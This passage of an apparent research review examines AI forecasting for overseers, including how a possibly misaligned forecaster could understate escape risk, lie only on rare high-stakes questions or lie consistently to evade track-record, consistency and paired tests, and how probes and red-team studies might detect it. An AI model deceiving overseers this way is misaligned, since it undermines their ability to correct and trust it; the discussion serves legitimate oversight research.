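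The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI did far better, but we can't tell from the study whether their method was the reason, because they chose it themselves and also scored higher than the others on curiosity and intellectual humility. Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth, compared with 21% of the others who had AI, but users rated the model only 1 or 2 out of 10. Overseers might also dislike and avoid the tools that make them think hardest.

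AI can also help a group without giving it a forecast. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), small teams of baseball fans discussed upcoming games in a chat room. In half the trials, an AI agent followed the discussion, searched the web for facts the team seemed to lack, and posted them. Teams with the agent picked the winner 76% of the time, compared with 60% for teams without it, and their error in predicting the result was 25% lower.

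The agent had no clear effect on predictions of how many runs the teams would score. When Schumann and colleagues analyzed both kinds of question together, its effect on predicting winners was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). Most of these researchers work for Unanimous AI, the company behind the chat platform, so an independent group should repeat the trial.

Human involvement doesn't always improve a forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which full automation did best for short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combining people and machines, finds that the combination often improves accuracy but that getting people to trust the machine the right amount remains a problem.

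### Whether institutions act on forecasts

The trials measured people's accuracy, but overseers benefit only if better forecasts lead to better decisions. Organizations have been slow to adopt even human forecasting. Finnveden guesses that experienced professionals are slow to change their habits, and that forecasting methods are useful but not useful enough to let outsiders outcompete them. AI forecasting may spread faster because people are already used to measuring AI's performance with numbers, and because AI should eventually have large advantages over human experts.

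Forethought warns that an organization may not adopt a tool even if the organization as a whole would benefit. A particular person or team has to risk their reputation and budget on it. An official may have to answer for following an AI forecast that turns out badly, but may never be questioned for ignoring a good one.

Even people who believe in AI forecasting may reject a forecast they dislike. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centers do. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's allies were putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He didn't give up hope, because he thought the question was too unlike the ones AI forecasters are good at.

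He may have been right, since AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters in the past. The campaign might also be worthwhile at a 1% chance if the treaty would do enough good. Its donors would need to know how much their money raised the chance, which these forecasts didn't estimate. But overseers could use Alexander's reason to ignore almost any unwelcome forecast about advanced AI, because most of the important questions are unusual.

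AI companies and governments sometimes seek forecasts. Alexander mentions that Google DeepMind used human superforecasters to predict the risks from one of its models. Hunt (2026) reports in *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks* that Britain's Foreign Office and its national weather service, the Met Office, are to work together on AI weather forecasts that help countries prepare for extreme weather. Weather is an easier case than politics, because forecasters can check their predictions every day and officials already know how to respond to a storm warning. Neither example shows that an AI forecast changed a decision about AI.

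Governments can also trust AI too much. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* covers a report that "entirely false" AI-generated intelligence almost started a war with China. The error was in intelligence rather than forecasting, but officials who trusted a bad forecast could make a similar mistake.

### Copying a misaligned AI's strategy

Overseers who get good advice and act on it might still lose to a misaligned AI if it has strategies that people can't use. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers the possibility that it has no such strategies. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size, helped by aligned AI, has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much influence.

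The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. An extra mark never hurts in tic-tac-toe, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore can't have such a strategy.

If the assumption holds for AI, people with aligned AI can copy whatever works for a misaligned AI. If it trades shares and uses the profits to buy computers, they can do the same. If they start with 90% of the world's money and computing power, and misaligned AI with the other 10%, they could expect to keep about 90% of the influence. Better forecasting methods that both sides could use wouldn't change that share much, so the fourth premise would be false.

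Christiano proposed the strategy-stealing assumption for the sake of argument. Wei Dai suggested in the comments that people might treat it as a goal and try to make it true. Dai also thought it could fail because people make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't. For example, they may not care enough about the distant future, or may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that goes along with its users' mistakes would then do worse than a misaligned AI that has no users to obey.

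Christiano replied that people wouldn't have to plan every step. An owner could tell an AI to make money and keep the owner in control of the company and its profits. Christiano worried more that people would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Accurate forecasts of what such an AI would do could help prevent that.

Humans and a misaligned AI also have different weaknesses. People need food and clean air, so the AI could threaten them with an engineered disease, and they couldn't threaten it the same way. Advance warning would help people prepare, but they might have to spend far more on protection than the AI spent on the disease.

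### Tools for groups of people

One reader of Dai's proposal to make AI more strategically competent suggested instead building tools that help groups of people strategize better. Such tools might give overseers many of the same benefits with less risk, because people would still set the goals and make the decisions. As a simple example, the AI agent in the baseball trial supplied facts, and the team made the forecast.

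Forethought describes several more ambitious tools:

- With an open-source intelligence tool, a user could click on a news story about an AI company and see several possible explanations for what the company did, with the evidence for each.
- A negotiation tool could go through a huge number of possible agreements and estimate what each party would think of them.
- An AI inspector could check whether companies were keeping to a treaty without revealing their secrets to one another.

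The tools would address different causes of bad decisions. The first could correct a regulator's false beliefs about a company. The other two could help when everyone understands the danger but nobody is willing to slow down alone.

Such tools could also help the wrong people. Forethought warns that better coordination could let a small group gain power at everyone else's expense, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats. Intelligence tools would work best for those who already have private information, although Forethought's best guess is that the public would still benefit.

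If a group keeps people in charge, it can't carry out a plan as well as an AI agent could when the plan is too complicated for the group to understand or has to change every few minutes. This makes the strategy-stealing assumption less likely to hold. Overseers could let an AI agent act for them, as Christiano's company owner does, but they would then depend on that agent being aligned.

AI agents may gain strategic skill from tools built for people. If developers train a model to predict how negotiators will respond, anyone with access to it could use it in an agent that negotiates for itself.

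## Whether a possibly misaligned forecaster can be trusted

Better advice helps overseers only if it is honest, and the AI giving it could itself be misaligned. Suppose an AI company asks its forecaster how likely the company's newest model is to escape during a computer upgrade. A forecaster that wanted the model to escape could say 20% when it believed 30%, and the company might then go ahead with the upgrade.

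### Why a good record isn't enough

Years of accurate forecasts about elections and interest rates don't show that a forecaster is aligned, because a misaligned AI also has good reason to answer such questions honestly. Honest answers earn trust without hindering its goal, and it needs to lie only about the few questions that affect that goal.

These lies would barely affect its overall record. Saying 20% when the true chance is 30% adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score (lower is better) for that question. If the forecaster does this on one question in 100, its average score worsens by 0.0001.

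Overseers could instead look only at questions about dangerous AI where the forecaster said 20%. About 20% of those events should happen if it is honest, and 30% if it is lying in this way. Suppose overseers want a test with only a 5% chance of finding a bias in an honest forecaster and an 80% chance of catching the lying one. The number of questions they need is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) / (0.3 − 0.2)]² ≈ 137

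where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% and 80%. Out of 137 events, about 27 would happen if the forecaster were honest and about 41 if it were lying. Overseers would conclude that it was understating the risk if 37 or more happened.

Smaller or rarer lies take far more questions to detect:

| What the forecaster does | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Says 1% when the true chance is 20% | 14 |
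| Says 20% when the true chance is 30% | 137 |
| Says 20% when the true chance is 30%, but only on one in ten of these questions | About 12,700 |

Overseers will never get 137 similar questions with known answers from decisions about dangerous AI. Many of the questions will have no known answer, because if the company postpones the upgrade, nobody learns whether the model would have escaped. Even waiting for 14 questions is too long if the first lie leads to an escape. Overseers could add invented questions about dangerous AI, but these would help only if the forecaster couldn't tell them from real ones.

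### Flattery, pressure from developers and deliberate bias

A forecaster can also understate a risk without a goal of its own. It may have learned to give answers people want to hear, or its developer may have trained it to give reassuring answers about the developer's products. AI companies have a commercial incentive to do this because repeated warnings from their models about AI development hurt their business.

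| Cause | How the forecaster might answer | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | It gives a lower risk to an executive who wants to go ahead than to a worried safety researcher | Ask the same question as different people |
| Pressure from developers | It gives everyone a low risk for its developer's models | Change only the name of the company |
| Deliberate bias | It gives a low risk when this helps its own goal | Change only whether the answer could affect that goal |

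Lukas Finnveden of Forethought suggests that independent evaluators publish the results of such tests. They would report how often an AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. They would also check whether it becomes more evasive, or relies on different sources, when a question touches on politics or its developer's business.

These tests are better at detecting flattery and developer pressure than deliberate bias. A forecaster that flatters people out of habit has no reason to hide it, but one that misleads them on purpose might guess what the evaluators are comparing and give the same answer to both versions.

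### Checking answers against each other

Overseers can check a forecaster's answers for consistency before the outcomes are known. Suppose that, in separate conversations, the forecaster estimates a 50% chance that a new model will get internet access, a 10% chance that the model will try to escape if it gets access, and a 2% chance that it will try to escape overall. The first two estimates imply that the overall chance is at least 5%, so at least one of the three is wrong. Honest forecasters also make such mistakes, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the forecaster lied.

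A misaligned AI can also lie consistently. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, give an example from medicine. Doctors know that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients, and they ask an AI whether some new piece of information about patients predicts who will benefit. The information divides the patients into two groups:

| Group | Share of patients | Treatment actually works for | AI says it works for |
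|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Everyone | Nobody |
| B | 60% | Nobody | Two-thirds |

Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with everything the doctors know. They treat everyone in group B, and the treatment fails every time.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many decisions the AI can affect. If the doctors know that the treatment works for only 25% of patients, and they give the AI information that picks out just 1% of them, a lie can lead them to treat at most that 1% wrongly. This works well in medicine, where each decision affects one patient, but it helps less with deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because a single lie could lead to its release.

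### Asking several forecasters

Overseers could put the same question to forecasters from different developers. If three forecasters say 3%, 28% and 31%, the low answer stands out, and overseers who use the middle answer, 28%, lose little accuracy even if the first forecaster is lying. The middle answer would mislead them if two of the three were lying in the same direction. If each forecaster independently has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least two are is 2.8%.

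That figure depends heavily on the three models being independent. If all three developers use similar training methods, or train their models on each other's answers, a flaw that makes one model misaligned could make them all misaligned. In the worst case, the chance that all three are misaligned is 10%, the same as for one. Three copies of the same model would offer no protection against a goal they share.

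Finnveden suggests that groups with different political views each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the AIs come to agree. Agreement would be good evidence on politically divisive questions. It would be weaker evidence on questions about AI if every group started from a model made by one of the same few companies, since those companies all want AI to look safe.

### Reading what a forecaster doesn't say

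A forecaster that says 20% but believes 30% might reveal the difference in its internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether probes can recover information that a forecaster leaves out. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast answered each question and stated its confidence. The researchers then trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer would be right.

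On 3,020 new forecasts, the probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe did not improve resolution, meaning it was no better than the model at separating right answers from wrong ones. A similar probe reduced the calibration error of GLM-4.7-Flash, a general-purpose model, from 0.287 to 0.054.

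The probe's calibration error rose to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed in subject and format from its training questions. This was still slightly better than the model's 0.178. Questions about an AI escape would probably differ even more from the training questions.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the model's written reasoning reveals what its forecasts depend on. They removed one news article at a time from the evidence and found 460 cases in which this changed the model's stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of them (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In 78.5% of those, a probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast.

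In another test, the evidence for each of 489 questions included a fake article. The article misled the model on 81% of the questions in ways the model's citations revealed, and misled it without being mentioned on only 2.5%. The model usually cited what had misled it, but it was easy to mislead, so an outsider who planted false news could bias even an honest forecaster.

Overseers who read only the model's reasoning may miss much of what determines a forecast. When the researchers made a larger version of the model answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. Reasoning before answering improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

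Sarfati and colleagues call their probes lie detectors, but nothing in the experiment gave the model a reason to lie. The model left things out of its reasoning without trying to mislead anyone. A stricter test would train a model to understate one kind of risk on purpose, then check whether a probe trained without examples of such lies could detect them.

### Whether people would notice

Finnveden has proposed a study of whether people can spot bad AI advice for themselves. It would use questions about the next one to 12 months, so that the answers arrive soon. A red team, playing the part of an attacker, would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible. Other people would make forecasts with its help, and researchers would see whether they noticed the problem or made terrible forecasts. A comparison group with an honest adviser would show how often people wrongly suspect good advice.

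Finnveden thinks that if the red team succeeded, overseers should assume a misaligned AI could mislead them about anything more than a few weeks away. It could probably also mislead them about nearer events in rare, high-stakes situations that it could recognize.

Several experiments resemble this study, but each differs in an important way. In one, Schoenegger and colleagues told an assistant to be overconfident, and it still made people's forecasts more accurate. However, they had instructed it to reason badly rather than to mislead anyone.

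*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate deception. People earned money for right answers in a ten-question quiz that mixed forecasting questions with trivia and illusions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a person paid to succeed argued for it. But the AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so it never built up a good record, and it became less persuasive as the quiz went on.

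An experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, is closer to the case of a forecaster that saves its lies for important questions. Students discussed five questions, mostly about science and logic, with GPT-4.5. On the last one, the AI always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95% sure of. The researchers varied whether the AI had been right about the first four questions and whether the students learned the correct answers as they went along:

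| AI's record on the first four questions | Students who switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so the AI's record seems to matter only when people can see it. Feedback protected students from an adviser that was always wrong, but it probably made them more vulnerable to one that was honest until the last question. An AI forecaster with a published record on elections is in the same position as the second adviser.

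Students were also bad at recognizing intent. In an earlier version of the experiment, students whose adviser had been wrong four times rated it about as likely to have made mistakes as to have misled them on purpose, even though the researchers had told it to argue for the wrong answers.

People may be harder to influence when they are deciding what they want rather than what is true. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Talking it over with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another person didn't change what they decided.

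Warnings can reduce a misaligned AI's influence on its users. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less toward the AI's objective. But the interface looks for tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority, and a forecaster can mislead people without them by saying 20% instead of 30%.

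The red-team study would therefore have to measure both how the adviser behaves and how much it damages people's forecasts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people, similarly distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative cues from how much people's beliefs or choices change.

### When to rely on AI advice

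Overseers can trust a forecaster with some types of decision and not others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that handing over every possible decision to an AI makes sense only if its values are almost exactly the same as one's own. Handing over one type of decision can make sense even if their values differ, just as people use a financial adviser who charges more than they would like because the adviser knows more than they do. A government could similarly use a forecaster for flood warnings but not for decisions about AI.

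Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that such limits will become harder to keep as AI improves, because developers that insist on human decisions will fall behind. Redwood, an AI safety research group, therefore considers what it would take to let AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing a strategy. It thinks the systems would have to meet several conditions:

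- They aren't scheming, which means secretly working against their overseers.
- They accept correction and shutdown.
- They use good judgment and real effort on questions where nobody can check the answer.
- They stay this way through the equivalent of years or decades of human work.
- They make their successors more trustworthy, not just more capable.

Redwood would hand over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, because it expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme. It tentatively gives a well-prepared handover a better than 90% chance of success, even if the developer is only about a month ahead of other dangers, such as a rival's AI. But it considers a rushed handover very risky and would much rather have more time.

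Redwood mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming by other means, so that estimate doesn't settle whether to trust a possibly misaligned forecaster. Redwood says its proposed behavioral tests probably wouldn't be reliable against an AI that was trying to pass them. Until developers can rule out scheming, people could keep making the strategic decisions while AI does other work, but this would be slower.

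In April 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* described two main risks of rapid progress in AI tools that help people work out what is true. The first is epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers people away from the truth and nobody notices, because its developers had no good measure of truth to train it on. The second is trust lock-in, in which people come to rely on an untrustworthy tool and better tools can't replace it. Forethought also worries that whoever has the best tools could use them to gain power, and that people who depend on AI could lose the ability to reason critically.

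Forethought thinks forecasting is less vulnerable to epistemic misalignment than most uses of AI, because outcomes show who was right. It makes an exception for very long-run forecasts. The same exception should cover decisions about dangerous AI, which also provide few outcomes to learn from. These decisions are also vulnerable to trust lock-in, because a government that has relied on a forecaster for years on election and trade questions may keep relying on it for questions about AI.

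To prevent this, Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect these tools. Anyone who can ask a forecaster questions can run consistency tests, but probes need access to the model's internal activity, which its developer would have to provide.

Forethought and Redwood also differ in how much they expect from using AI to check and improve other AI. Redwood is fairly confident that a sufficiently trustworthy system would make each successor more trustworthy, so that early flaws shrink. Forethought worries that subtle errors in the first systems could grow. For example, if the first system gives misleading advice on 10% of important questions, five generations that each halve the error rate would bring it down to 0.3%, while five that each raise it by half would bring it up to 76%. Redwood says it is unclear how this process would work, or how good the first system would have to be.
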